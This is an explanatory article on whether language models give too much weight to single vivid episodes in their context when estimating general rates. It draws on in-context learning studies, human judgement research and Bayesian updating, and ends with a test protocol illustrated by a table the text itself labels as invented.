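# Do language models overweight salient episodes in their context when inferring global facts?

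## Episodes, global facts and how a language model uses its context

Large language models often read about one particular event just before they answer a question about the world in general. Suppose a model is running as an agent, working through a task by itself and calling outside tools, and one of its database queries times out. The model concludes that the database is unreliable and does the rest of the job by a slower route, even though it has already read a log of earlier calls that contains 400 successful queries and no other failure. The timeout is decent evidence that the database is having trouble right now, and a good reason to try again, but it is very weak evidence about how reliable the database is in general. If the agent saves its conclusion as advice for later runs, they may repeat the mistake.

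The context is all the text a model has when it answers: instructions, documents, earlier turns of the conversation, and tool results. An episode is a single event or case described in the context, like the timeout. A global fact is one that holds beyond the context, such as the share of a tool's calls that fail, the frequency of a disease in a population, or the current year. For many global facts, the sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant population, before considering the case at hand. In the example, the base rate comes from the log. A model overweights an episode when it moves its estimate of a global fact further than the episode warrants, given the information it already had and how the episode came into the context.

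### Trained knowledge and the text at hand

A language model's answer draws on information stored in its parameters during training and on information in its context. The parameters are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output. They stay fixed in ordinary use, so the model learns from a log or a news story through in-context learning, which means that examples in the context change its answers without changing its parameters.

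What a model learned in training can conflict with what it reads in its context. For example, a model may have seen thousands of times in training that Einstein was born in Ulm, and then read a document that gives his birthplace as Munich. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier studies of such conflicts, which found that models tend to keep the trained answer when they are confident of it and follow the document when the fact is unfamiliar.

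Models must learn this habit from their training text, since nobody programs it in. To find out how, Kim and colleagues invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major, and trained small models from scratch on short biographies of them. Then they put biographies with altered details into the context and checked whether the models' answers matched the trained details or the altered ones.

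When each document gave a person's details only once, the models learned to recall them but never learned to read details off the context. When each document contained two paraphrases of the same biography, the models learned to do both, because the first paraphrase helps to predict the second. But these models consistently followed the context, even when it contradicted details they had learned very well. When the researchers replaced details in the first paraphrase with random ones, at a rate of just 1%, the models came to favor their trained answers over the context late in training.

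The models also got worse at using the context at all, and by the end they gave the correct detail only 31.5% of the time for new people whose biographies were in the context. Accuracy on new people rose to 84.0% when the training text mentioned a few people very often and most people rarely, as real text does. These models moved towards the trained answer for the most frequent 5% of people and stayed with the context for the least frequent 5%. For the rare people, they sometimes followed an altered biography even though they could give the right answer without it. Models trained on similarly uneven text without any errors kept following the context.

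Something similar happens in real models. Kim and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. Models of every size they tested preferred the context early in training and their trained knowledge later, and the shift was strongest in the largest models. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests, reversed the shift. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters gave its trained answer in 87% of conflicts before instruction tuning and 18% afterwards, while altered answers rose from 5% to 78%. In Olmo-7B, another open model, trained answers fell from 55% to 21% and altered answers rose from 39% to 72%.

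Both models are small and old by now, and the percentages probably do not carry over to current assistants. The tests also differ from the timeout example in that an altered biography directly states the answer to the question, while an episode is only one data point on a global fact, and the model has to work out how much weight to give it. Still, the results give some reason to expect that episodes will move a model most on topics its training barely covers, such as a company's in-house database. This is not a fault in itself, since someone who has never used a tool should learn more from its first failure than someone who has used it for years. The problem in the example is that the 400 lines in the same context gave the model the equivalent of those years of use.

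### How attention heads copy from earlier text

Researchers understand part of the mechanism behind in-context learning fairly well. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies the induction head, a type of attention head that matches and then copies. Suppose the context contains "light, cat, table, water" and later "light, cat" again. The head finds the earlier "cat" and raises the probability that "table", the word that followed it, comes next. This doesn't depend on what the words mean, and it works on random sequences.

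In very small models, two heads do this together. A head in the first layer adds to each token's entry a copy of the token before it, so the entry for "table" also carries "cat". When the current token is "cat", a head in the second layer finds the entry that carries "cat" and copies its token, "table", forward. In another arrangement, the first head finds the earlier "cat" and passes on its position. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, Li and colleagues found several heads that behave this way. The clearest of them scored 0.96 for matching, where 1 is the maximum, and 0.53 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1.

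The same heads attended more to tokens close to the match than to distant ones, and more to tokens after the match than to tokens before it. People show both patterns when they recall a list of words. After recalling one word, they tend to recall its neighbours, and the next word more often than the previous one.

An induction head alone would probably not produce the mistake about the database. If the log lists the 400 successful calls and the one failure line by line in the same format, the head can look back to 400 places where "success" came next and only one where "error" did, so copying should favour success. That may change if someone has compressed the successes into a single line, "400 of 400 queries succeeded", while the one failure runs to a page of error messages, because most of the text available for copying is then about failure. This is conjecture, though, and Li and colleagues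 expect heads in large models to behave in more sophisticated ways than the ones they studied. Judging a tool's reliability also takes several more steps than predicting the next word of a repeated list.

### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed a more abstract account of in-context learning, which describes what it computes rather than the mechanism involved. They proposed that it is implicit Bayesian inference, which follows Bayes' rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. On this view, a model reading a prompt behaves as if it were inferring which hidden topic or task produced the text, and then predicts accordingly. Training would encourage this because a document usually stays on one subject, so a model can predict the later sentences well only if it infers from the early ones what kind of document it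 is reading. A prompt with a few worked examples requires the same inference. Xie and colleagues proved their result for artificial text with a simple statistical structure, so the proof doesn't show how closely real models approximate Bayesian inference on real text.

The account does not hold exactly. If it did, there would be little overweighting beyond what came from bad starting assumptions. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave open models the results of coin tosses, either as a list of outcomes or as a count of heads and tails. To an ideal Bayesian observer these are the same evidence, because the order of the tosses makes no difference. The researchers then picked cases where the list and the count had led a model to the same estimate, and added the same new tosses to both. In five of the six models they examined most closely, the estimates diverged.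 Sometimes the earlier tosses kept more influence as a list, and sometimes as a count. Across all nine models in the study, the largest came no closer to the ideal than the smallest. The discrepancy nearly vanished when a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context.

The Bayesian account explains rather well why a text predictor should learn from its context at all, but it poorly predicts how much a particular episode will change a particular model's inferences. Bayes' rule remains the standard of correct inference whether or not any model meets it.

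### What people do with single cases

Most of the hypotheses about which episodes get too much weight come from the psychology of human judgement. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argued that people estimate probabilities with a few rules of thumb, which are useful but lead to predictable errors. One is availability, where people judge an event to be likely if they can easily imagine it or recall instances of it. A burglary next door will raise a person's estimate of the whole city's burglary rate. Another is representativeness, where people judge by resemblance, which leads them to trust small samples too much.

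In one of their problems, a small hospital has 15 births a day and a larger one has 45, and people are asked which has more days on which at least 60% of the babies are boys. The answer is the small one, because chance produces such a day about 30% of the time with 15 births and about 12% of the time with 45. Most people answered that such days would be equally common at both, and the rest split about evenly between the two hospitals. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, give the usual explanation that people compare 60% with the expected 50%, find the resemblance equally good in both cases, and don't consider the sample size.

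People also made little use of base rates in some of the experiments that Nisbett and colleagues review. In one, Nisbett and Borgida described to subjects a study whose participants had heard what seemed to be someone in a nearby room having an epileptic seizure. They told some subjects that most of the participants had never helped, or had helped only after a long delay. This did not change the subjects' predictions about whether one particular participant would help quickly.

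That experiment tests inference from a population to a single case. The agent with the timeout reasons from a single case to the population, as did readers in an experiment by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980). A vivid story about one person who abused the welfare system made their attitudes towards welfare less positive. According to a textbook summary, Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, this happened whether the researchers had described the person as typical or atypical of welfare recipients.

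That label should matter a great deal, because you can infer very little about the usual case from one you have been told is unusual. However, a change in someone's attitude doesn't show that their estimate has changed. A reader could come away angrier about welfare abuse without changing their belief about how many recipients commit it, and that would not be an error of inference. It is therefore better to test language models by asking for a number, such as the percentage of recipients who break the rules.

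Griffin and Tversky (1992) proposed a more general hypothesis that predicts errors in both directions. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, illustrates it with a letter of recommendation, where the warmth of the letter is the strength of the evidence and the writer's credibility is its weight. People focus on strength and adjust too little for weight, so they are overconfident when evidence is striking but thin, and underconfident when it is unimpressive but plentiful. Griffin and Tversky tested this with games of chance, using the proportion in a sample as strength and the sample size as weight. Four heads in five tosses looks more dramatic than 60 in 100, but the 60 are much better evidence that a coin favours heads.

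In the database example, the timeout is striking but provides little evidence, while the 400 successes are dull but provide much more. An agent could go wrong by giving the timeout too much weight or the successes too little, and we couldn't tell which from its final answer alone.

People do not always reason this badly. Nisbett and colleagues point out that it sounds odd for a man to say he can't understand why all three of his grandchildren are boys, because that could easily be chance, but the same remark sounds sensible if he has nine grandchildren, all boys. They found that people were more likely to reason statistically when the sampling process was clear, when chance played an obvious role, or when their culture expected statistical thinking about the subject. Training in statistics also helped. If models resemble people in this respect, the wording of a test could determine its result.

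But that "if" needs testing, because a human bias suggests a hypothesis about language models and is not evidence about them. The resemblance between induction heads and human recall concerns the order in which items are recalled, which is very different from judging how common something is. Models are also trained on text that contains both the human errors and textbook corrections of them, so they might have learned either. In the coin-toss experiments of Li, Wu and colleagues, the difficulty depended largely on whether the evidence was presented as a list or a count, which is different from how striking it was. The classic problems are also so famous that they and their answers may well have been in the training data. A correct answer to the two-hospitals problem is therefore weak evidence unless the model also solves a problem with new numbers and an unfamiliar setting.

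## Working out how far an episode should move an estimate

To judge whether a model gave an episode too much weight, a tester has to know how much weight it deserved. Bayes' rule gives this weight once the tester has settled several facts about the episode. Depending on those facts, the same event can justify a large change in the estimate in one test and no change in another.

For a claim that is either true or false, the rule is simplest when written with odds:

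posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. For the agent whose database query timed out, suppose the database is down 0.1% of the time, 80% of queries fail while it is down, and 0.1% fail otherwise. A failure is then 800 times as probable during an outage as at other times, so the odds of an outage rise from 1:999 to 800:999, a probability of about 44%.

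### Updating an estimate of a rate

The database's general failure rate needs a different calculation because it can be anything from 0 to 100%. Statisticians often describe a belief about a rate *p* with a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which works like a record of *a* earlier hits (cases with the property in question) and *b* earlier misses. Its mean is *a*/(*a*+*b*), and its evidence weight, *a*+*b*, is the number of observations the belief is equivalent to.

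Now suppose that n new cases contain k hits. The prior gives each value of p a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and the chance of the new data is proportional to p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which just adds the exponents. The result is Beta(a+k, b+n−k), and the new estimate is

(a+k)/(a+b+n)

The beta-binomial update can be used to calculate how far one episode should move an estimated success rate. Suppose a tool has succeeded in 206 of 240 runs, and start from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every success rate is equally probable. Updating on those runs gives Beta(207, 35), with a mean of 85.5%. One more failure lowers the estimate to 207/243, or 85.2%. It would take about 54 failures in a row to lower it to 70%, so an agent that estimates 70% after a single failure has badly overweighted that failure.

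For the 400 successful database queries, the same method gives an estimated failure rate of 0.25% before the timeout and 0.50% after it. The timeout doubles the estimate but raises it by only a quarter of a percentage point, so a tester should decide beforehand whether to measure relative or absolute change.

In the second example, the reader estimates the base rate of a disease in a population at 2% and represents this belief as a Beta(2, 98) prior. If three randomly drawn people all have the disease, the estimate rises to 5/103, or 4.9%.

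That answer depends on how many observations the base rate rests on, as well as on the 2% itself. If the base rate rested on 1,000 observations, as in Beta(20, 980), the same three cases would raise it only to 2.3%. If it rested on 10, they would raise it to 25%. A prompt that gives the base rate as "about 2%", with no source, therefore does not determine the right answer. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) makes the general point that such conclusions hold only given the probability assumptions behind them. By the same formula, a model that goes from 2% to 25% after these three cases is weighting its base rate as if it rested on 10 observations. This is a mistake only if the information available to the model supported a greater weight.

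Leaving an estimate unchanged can also be a mistake. *When Rituals Fail* explains, in discussing belief in rituals, that a failure always lowers the probability that something works, though only slightly if the prior belief is strong. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) found a model that adjusted its estimates too little. They compared people and models on a game in which players see a few numbers from a hidden concept, such as the multiples of 5, and judge which other numbers belong.

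From one example, people and a Bayesian benchmark generalised to nearby numbers and to numbers that fitted a simple rule. OpenAI's o1-mini, now an old model, mostly accepted only the number it had seen. With four examples, o1-mini came about as close to the benchmark as people did. The benchmark would have generalised even more widely if it hadn't assumed that the examples were a random sample from the concept, so o1-mini would still have generalised too narrowly from one example.

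### How the cases came into the context

The figure of 4.9% holds only if the three patients are a random sample. In that case, the likelihood ratio is (0.05/0.02)³, or about 16 to 1 in favour of a 5% rate over a 2% rate. But if a journalist went looking for three people with the disease, and would have found them at any plausible rate, then finding three is equally probable at 2% and 5%. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the estimate stays at 2%.

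Psychologists distinguish weak sampling, where someone picks items without regard to a property and then checks for it, from strong sampling, where someone picks only from items that have it. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a reader learns that dogs and wolves both produce a substance, leptine. The reader starts with six equally probable ideas about which animals produce it, and the fact rules out three, leaving canines, placental mammals and all mammals.

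Under weak sampling, each of these three now has a probability of one third. Under strong sampling, the probability of canines rises to about 99%, because someone choosing two animals from a list of all leptine-producing mammals would rarely pick two canines if the list included many other mammals. So cases that someone chose for having a property may be strong evidence of where the property occurs, even when they provide no evidence of how common it is.

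People take some account of how examples were chosen. Hayes and colleagues told half of their 184 participants that someone had chosen the example animals to illustrate the variety of living things with a certain property, and the other half that a student had found them by opening a book at random pages. They reinforced each story with filler questions that fit it. Participants then rated how likely it was that a whole category, such as all mammals, had the property. The ratings averaged 4.3 out of 7 for deliberate choice and 5.2 for random pages, a difference in the direction the Bayesian analysis predicts.

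Readers often don't know how someone chose the cases, but the cases themselves are a clue. *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013) gives the example of a series of Brazilian babies who all turn out to be boys. Most people would soon conclude that the sample isn't random, and the paper suggests a mixed model that gives some probability to deliberate selection.

In the case of the three patients, three random draws under Beta(2, 98) would all be hits only about once in 43,000 tries. Under such a model, even a reader who began 99% sure that the draws were random should end up more than 99% sure that someone picked the hits on purpose, if that is the only alternative. That reader should leave the estimate at almost exactly 2%. A language model whose estimate doesn't move in this test may therefore be discounting the prompt's claim that the draws were random.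 A less extreme sample avoids this problem, because 3 hits in 60 random draws are believable and raise the estimate to 3.1%.

In ordinary use, too, a reader can reasonably doubt that an episode was sampled at random, because people usually mention an event for a reason. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* reviews evidence that people do not always treat examples as random samples, especially when another person supplied them. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes rhetorical sampling, in which a speaker picks evidence to persuade. A reader who suspects this may reasonably wonder why the speaker offered nothing stronger.

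The same issue arises with a single true statement. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle in which two of three prisoners, A, B and C, will die. A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names C. If A merely rules out the possibility that C survives, A's own chance of dying falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But if the jailer would have picked at random whenever both B and C were to die, A's chance is still 2/3. And if the jailer avoids naming C whenever possible, the answer means that B is safe and A will certainly die.

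A reader can take a true report at face value only if the report was equally probable in every situation that would make it true. This condition holds fairly rarely. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for readers who don't know how a report was produced.

The same difficulty arises in an agent's context if a monitoring program forwards failed calls and discards the rest. The agent would then see a page of failures at almost any failure rate, so it can infer little about the rate unless it also knows the total number of calls. Receiving no failure reports can also be informative, but only if the program would have reported a failure.

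### Related cases and faulty reports

The beta-binomial update also assumes that the cases are independent. If three reports in the context describe the same randomly drawn patient, they count as one hit, and the 2% estimate should rise to 3.0%, not 4.9%. Experiments with copied records test whether models make this correction. Three patients from one household should raise the estimate to somewhere between those two figures, since they may have caught the disease from one another.

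Tools can depend on each other in a similar way. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers outages up to August 2024 at eight AI services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time. If all three fail on one day, that is therefore closer to one episode than to three. The researchers found no such link between services from different companies.

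Reports can also be wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) distinguishes a tool's response from the resulting state of the world because the two can differ. For instance, a query may time out after the database has executed it. Suppose a test for the disease correctly flags 90% of patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. At a base rate of 2%, only about 27% of positive results are correct. Three positive results from three random people then justify an estimate of 2.9%, provided the errors are independent and the reader knows the error rates.

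### When failures cluster or the world changes

The calculation that gave the small drop from 85.5% to 85.2% assumed that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, but real failures often cluster. In Chu and colleagues' data, most incidents took between half an hour and three hours to resolve, so a call that failed because of an incident would probably fail again a few minutes later. About 35% of Anthropic's incidents and 29% of OpenAI's also began within a day of the previous one. If incidents had occurred independently at a constant rate, with the same average gaps of 5.2 and 8.5 days, those percentages would have been about 17% and 11%.

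A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a tool succeeds 90% of the time in normal periods and 20% of the time in bad spells. It spends 6% of its runs in bad spells, and each spell has a 90% chance of lasting into the next run. Its long-run success rate is 85.8%, the same as 206 in 240. If an agent knows all this, but not how the latest runs went, and then sees one failure, it should put the chance of success on the next run at 68%. After a second failure in a row, this falls to 41%. If the agent sees one failure and no later results, the chance of success twenty runs later is back up to 84%.

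So if the alternative is a tool that works 60% of the time, the agent should stay with its current tool after one failure and switch after two. The agent's estimate of the long-run rate doesn't change in this example, because it already knows the rate. If it had to estimate the rate from a log, clustering would make the log less informative, so 240 runs of this tool would give about as precise an estimate as 50 independent runs.

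Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the exact rule for a related problem, where evidence comes from one of two sources and the source may switch at each step with a fixed probability H. They use the logarithm of the odds, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying:

new belief = discounted old belief + log likelihood ratio of the new evidence

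If H is 0, there is no discount, and the order of the evidence makes no difference. If H is 0.5, the old belief gets no weight. Between those values, the discount limits how sure the observer can be. With H at 0.1, no amount of past evidence can justify more than 90% confidence about the source of the next observation before it arrives.

Giving recent events extra weight is correct in some settings and an error in others. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* describes people who gave recent outcomes extra weight even when the underlying probability was constant. A prominent explanation, which the paper disputes, is that people wrongly assume the world is changing. The same explanation might apply to language models that discount old evidence.

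*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests how models choose between two tools. The model reads a log of both tools' past runs and, in one condition, learns that the better one has just failed. Half of the logs also state that failures are independent one-off events, which makes choosing the worse tool a clear error. When the log doesn't say this, Nakayashiki calls the choice only a deviation from the log, since the failure might point to a current fault. Advice that the model had written after the failure raised choices of the worse tool by about 4 percentage points with the statement and about 18 without it. Most of the effect therefore appeared where it is debatable whether the choice is an error.

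Switching tools can also look like an overreaction when it isn't one. If the alternative to the 85.5% tool succeeds 85.4% of the time, switching after one failure is correct. Nakayashiki avoids this problem by giving the tools equal costs and very different success rates. In one sample log, the better tool has 202 successes in 240 runs and the worse one has 145. With uniform priors, if the better tool then failed once and the worse one succeeded once, the better tool's estimated success rate would still be higher, at 83.5% compared with 60.5%.

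### Facts that the prompt lays down

Some people would object to this standard, arguing that users want models to follow the context. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) describes this as the normal expectation, even when a document contradicts the model's prior knowledge. A system prompt in *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) instructs the model to trust the context whenever it conflicts with that knowledge. The safety-testing platform in *aiXamine* (2025) includes FaithEval, a benchmark that rewards models for following a passage even when it contradicts common sense.

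The objection is right about stipulations, which are statements that set the answer to a question because the user has chosen it. If the user writes "assume that this tool fails in 30% of runs", then 30% is the correct answer whatever the log shows. But "this tool failed this morning" doesn't stipulate a rate. A model can accept that the failure happened and still put the tool's success rate at 85.2%. FaithEval likewise counts "unknown" as the faithful answer when a passage doesn't contain the information. A report of one failure doesn't contain a failure rate, so a model that infers a high rate from it is going beyond the document.

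The objection is also partly right when a question is vague. "Is the database reliable?" might be about the next query, which is a local fact, or about its record over the past year, which is a global one. After a timeout, "no" could be a good answer about the next query but a bad one about the past year. A user who supplies three medical records and asks how common a symptom is may just want to know how many of those three include it.

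A tester also cannot assume that a model will treat a stipulation as final. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), researchers told a model that a word had a new meaning. This strongly changed the model's predictions, but the predictions also depended on how a later sentence used the word.

### What to settle before calling a response overweighted

A tester should be able to answer these questions before running the test, and the model should be able to find the relevant facts in its context.

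- What exactly is the quantity? "The share of all queries in the past year that failed" has a right answer, while "how reliable is the database?" may not.
- Which statements are stipulations, and which are evidence?
- What is the starting estimate, and how many observations is it worth? Counts, such as 206 successes in 240 runs, answer both at once.
- Who or what selected the episodes, and would a sensible reader believe the description of how?
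- Are the episodes independent, or might they share a cause or a source?
- How often does this kind of report appear when the event didn't happen, and how often is it missing when the event did?
- Can the underlying rate change, and how long do bad spells last?
- If the model makes a choice instead of giving a number, what does each option cost, and would the best option stay the same after a correct update?
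- How far from the correct answer must a response be to count as an error, and on what scale?

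## Asking the model for its estimate before and after an episode

In the basic test, the tester gives the model background information and asks it to estimate a global fact. This answer is the prior. In a separate call, the tester adds the episode to the same text and asks the same question to get the posterior. If nothing else differs, the change between the two answers is the effect of the episode plus random variation, and the tester can compare it with the change that Bayes' rule implies.

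How the tester asks for an estimate can also create or hide an effect. The main choices are the readout (the method of getting an estimate from the model) and how much the model sees or writes before it answers.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

The tester can ask the model to state a number, or can read the probability it gives to each possible next token. Token probabilities come directly from the model's calculations, but companies often don't disclose them. They also work poorly in reasoning mode, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. As Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, those steps determine the answer, so the probabilities right after the question may not match the model's final answers.

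Token probabilities may also need rescaling. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Its confidence best matched its accuracy when they divided the raw scores behind its token probabilities by 3.3. For a choice between two answers, this also divides every change in the log odds by 3.3. A move from 50% to 96% becomes a move from 50% to 72%, so rescaling could change the conclusion about whether a model overreacted.

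Stated estimates are easier to get, and they seem informative in strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and inferred a single degree of belief from the answers. In the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as the inferred belief did. In weak models, it predicted them much less well.

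However, the two readouts can measure different things. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence in an answer mostly reflected whether it would later commit to that answer or withhold it, while token probabilities were more closely tied to whether the answer was correct. This finding concerns models' confidence in their own answers and may not carry over to estimates of a failure rate. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that which readout looks better can depend on how researchers compare them. It is safest to use the same readout in both calls, because a token-probability prior and a stated posterior could differ even if the episode had no effect.

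### One estimate or several

The probabilities that models give tend to cluster near the ends of the scale. Kamath and colleagues asked eight reasoning models how likely various everyday consequences were, and the models rarely gave answers in the middle of the range, where many human answers fell. If a model's first estimate is 100%, supporting evidence cannot raise it, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the model ignored the evidence.

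One possible fix is to ask for five estimates, each with a weight, and take the weighted average. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, compared this with asking for a single number. For two small open models and one OpenAI model, the table gives the share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95%, and the average movement in the expected direction.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
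|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Asking for five estimates reduced the crowding, but it also made the small models respond much less to the evidence. A follow-up, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), tested four other model setups on problems whose answers follow from Bayes' rule. The average error was 5.1 percentage points with one estimate and 10.5 with five weighted ones. It fell to 0.8 when the prompt asked for the calculation first. A better way to avoid crowding is therefore to ask for one number and choose a question whose correct answer is well away from 0 and 100.

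### Separate conversations and reasoning mode

If the tester asks for both estimates in one conversation, the model can see its first answer and may stick to it. Kumaran and colleagues measured this by asking models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then showing them advice that supposedly came from another model. In some runs they left the first answer visible, and in others they replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

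Asking for both estimates in a single conversation can therefore make an episode look less influential than it is, but it is still the right setup for studying an agent that has already committed to an estimate. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use both setups to check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

Reasoning mode adds variation to the estimates because the model may write different steps each time. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and took several estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation between estimates for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A tester should therefore rerun the reasoning for each estimate, not just collect many answers after a single chain of thought.

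Kamath and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort on 30 of their items and found no significant difference in any model's median estimate. Those items asked for everyday judgements with nothing to calculate, but when the question is about a log of successes and failures, a model may do the arithmetic only if it reasons first. It therefore makes sense to test with reasoning mode on and off and report the results separately.

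### Controls for noise and added text

Repeated runs show how much answers vary by chance. When Jhang sent the same single-estimate prompt twice, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for gpt-6.1-sol. With the first two models, a 10-point change after an episode would mean little unless it persisted over many runs. Kamath and colleagues took 30 answers per question. They also tried Claude Opus 4.6, which gave almost the same answer every time. Repeats reveal little about a model like that, so the tester should also vary the wording of the question.

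A neutral control passage shows whether any added text would have moved the estimate. It should be as long as the episode and unrelated to the question. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' stated political views shifted after extensive reading, and that the shifts persisted in Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 even when the researchers masked the sentences most relevant to the topic.

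Paired episodes that point in opposite directions deal with another problem, which is that a model might give higher numbers after any new information about the topic. Let p₀ be the prior, and let p₊ and p₋ be the posteriors after an episode that should raise the estimate and one that should lower it. The average movement in the right direction is

½ × [(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½ × (p₊ − p₋)

The prior cancels out of the average, and so does any shift that affects both posteriors equally. But the average can hide a difference in how strongly the model responds to supporting and opposing sentences. OLMo-2-7B's average of 20.0 points combined a rise of 14.4 after supporting sentences with a fall of 25.6 after opposing ones, so the tester should report both changes as well as the average.

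### "Hearsay or Fact?"

Jhang's study applies this paired design to 240 pairs of a premise and a hypothesis from an existing dataset. Each premise is a photo caption, and each hypothesis is a further claim about the scene. For each pair, people had written one sentence that makes the hypothesis more likely and another that makes it less likely. Jhang asked for the prior and each posterior in separate calls, and introduced the new sentence either as something "you learned" or with "Someone said that".

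The main tests covered 15 configurations, each a combination of a model, its settings and a way of running it. Two used all 240 pairs and the others used 120. Jhang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before the formal runs, which had 23,400 planned calls.

With the "you learned" wording and a single estimate, the average estimate moved in the annotated direction for all 15 configurations. The average movement ranged from 16.1 points for Xing4.0-29B to 28.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Depending on the configuration, between 5% and 25% of individual answers moved in the opposite direction, though many of these reversals were small enough to be noise.

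Some of the others were defensible. In one item, a person playing a blue guitar may be practising before a concert, and the sentence meant to support this places the person on a stage. Qwen3.5-4B's estimate fell from 95% to 10%, which is sensible if being on stage means the concert has started.

Changing "you learned" to "someone said" reduced the movement in the models' estimates in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. Jhang could not confirm a reduction for the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B. Some reduction is reasonable, since an anonymous report may be false. But movements in the wrong direction also became more common in all seven configurations for which Jhang compared the rates, so the models were not simply discounting the report.

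For example, one item's premise describes college football players, and the new sentence claims that they are all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its estimate from 80% to 0% when the prompt introduced this claim with "learned", but raised it to 100% when the prompt used "someone said". In the second case, the model may have dismissed the claim as incompatible with college football.

The annotations give only the direction of the correct change, not its size, so the study cannot show whether any model updated too much or too little. For example, we can't tell whether a movement of 28.9 points is better than one of 16.1. The hypotheses are also about the scene in the photograph, so the study tests inferences about a single situation, not a global fact.

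### Working out the size of the correct change

One way to calculate how much the estimate should change is to also ask the model for the two likelihoods in the likelihood ratio, then apply Bayes' rule to its own numbers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) did this with two models, and both reported posteriors below the ones their priors and likelihoods implied. This method only tests whether a model's numbers are consistent with each other, so a model that greatly exaggerates how much a single failure reveals about a tool would pass if its posterior were equally exaggerated.

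*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) takes all three quantities from token probabilities and measures the correlation between the expected and observed changes in log odds. A high correlation means stronger evidence changes the model's log odds more. But the correlation would still be perfect if every change were twice the expected size, so this measure can't detect uniform overweighting.

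The more direct solution is to ask for a number the tester can calculate, such as the success rate of the tool that succeeded in 206 of 240 runs.

### A protocol for one question

This version tests whether one new result moves the estimate too far. The long log makes the correct estimate almost independent of the model's prior about such tools. It also makes the correct change very small, so the test is poor at detecting underweighting.

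1. Write the background: "A tool succeeded in 206 of 240 runs. Runs are independent, and the success rate never changes."
2. Write an episode of about 80 words in which the team runs the tool once more, having agreed to report the result whatever it is, and the run fails. Make a second version in which it succeeds, keeping the other details the same.
3. Write a neutral passage of the same length, for example about the team's office.
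4. End every prompt with the same question: "What is the tool's long-run success rate? Give one percentage; decimals are allowed."
5. Decide what counts as an error. Here it is a change that differs from the correct one by more than 2 points.
6. Run each of the four prompts 30 times in new conversations, in random order, with the same model version and settings. Do this once with reasoning mode off and once with it on.
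7. Subtract the average answer after the neutral passage from the other averages, and compare the differences with the correct changes.

The results with reasoning mode off might look like this. **All the model's answers in this table are invented.** The correct answers assume a uniform prior.

| Text added to the background | Correct answer | Average of 30 answers | Standard deviation | Difference from neutral passage |
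|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.5% | 85.6% | 1.2 | +0.3 |
| Neutral passage | 85.5% | 85.3% | 1.3 | 0 |
| One failure | 85.2% | 79.1% | 4.0 | −6.2 |
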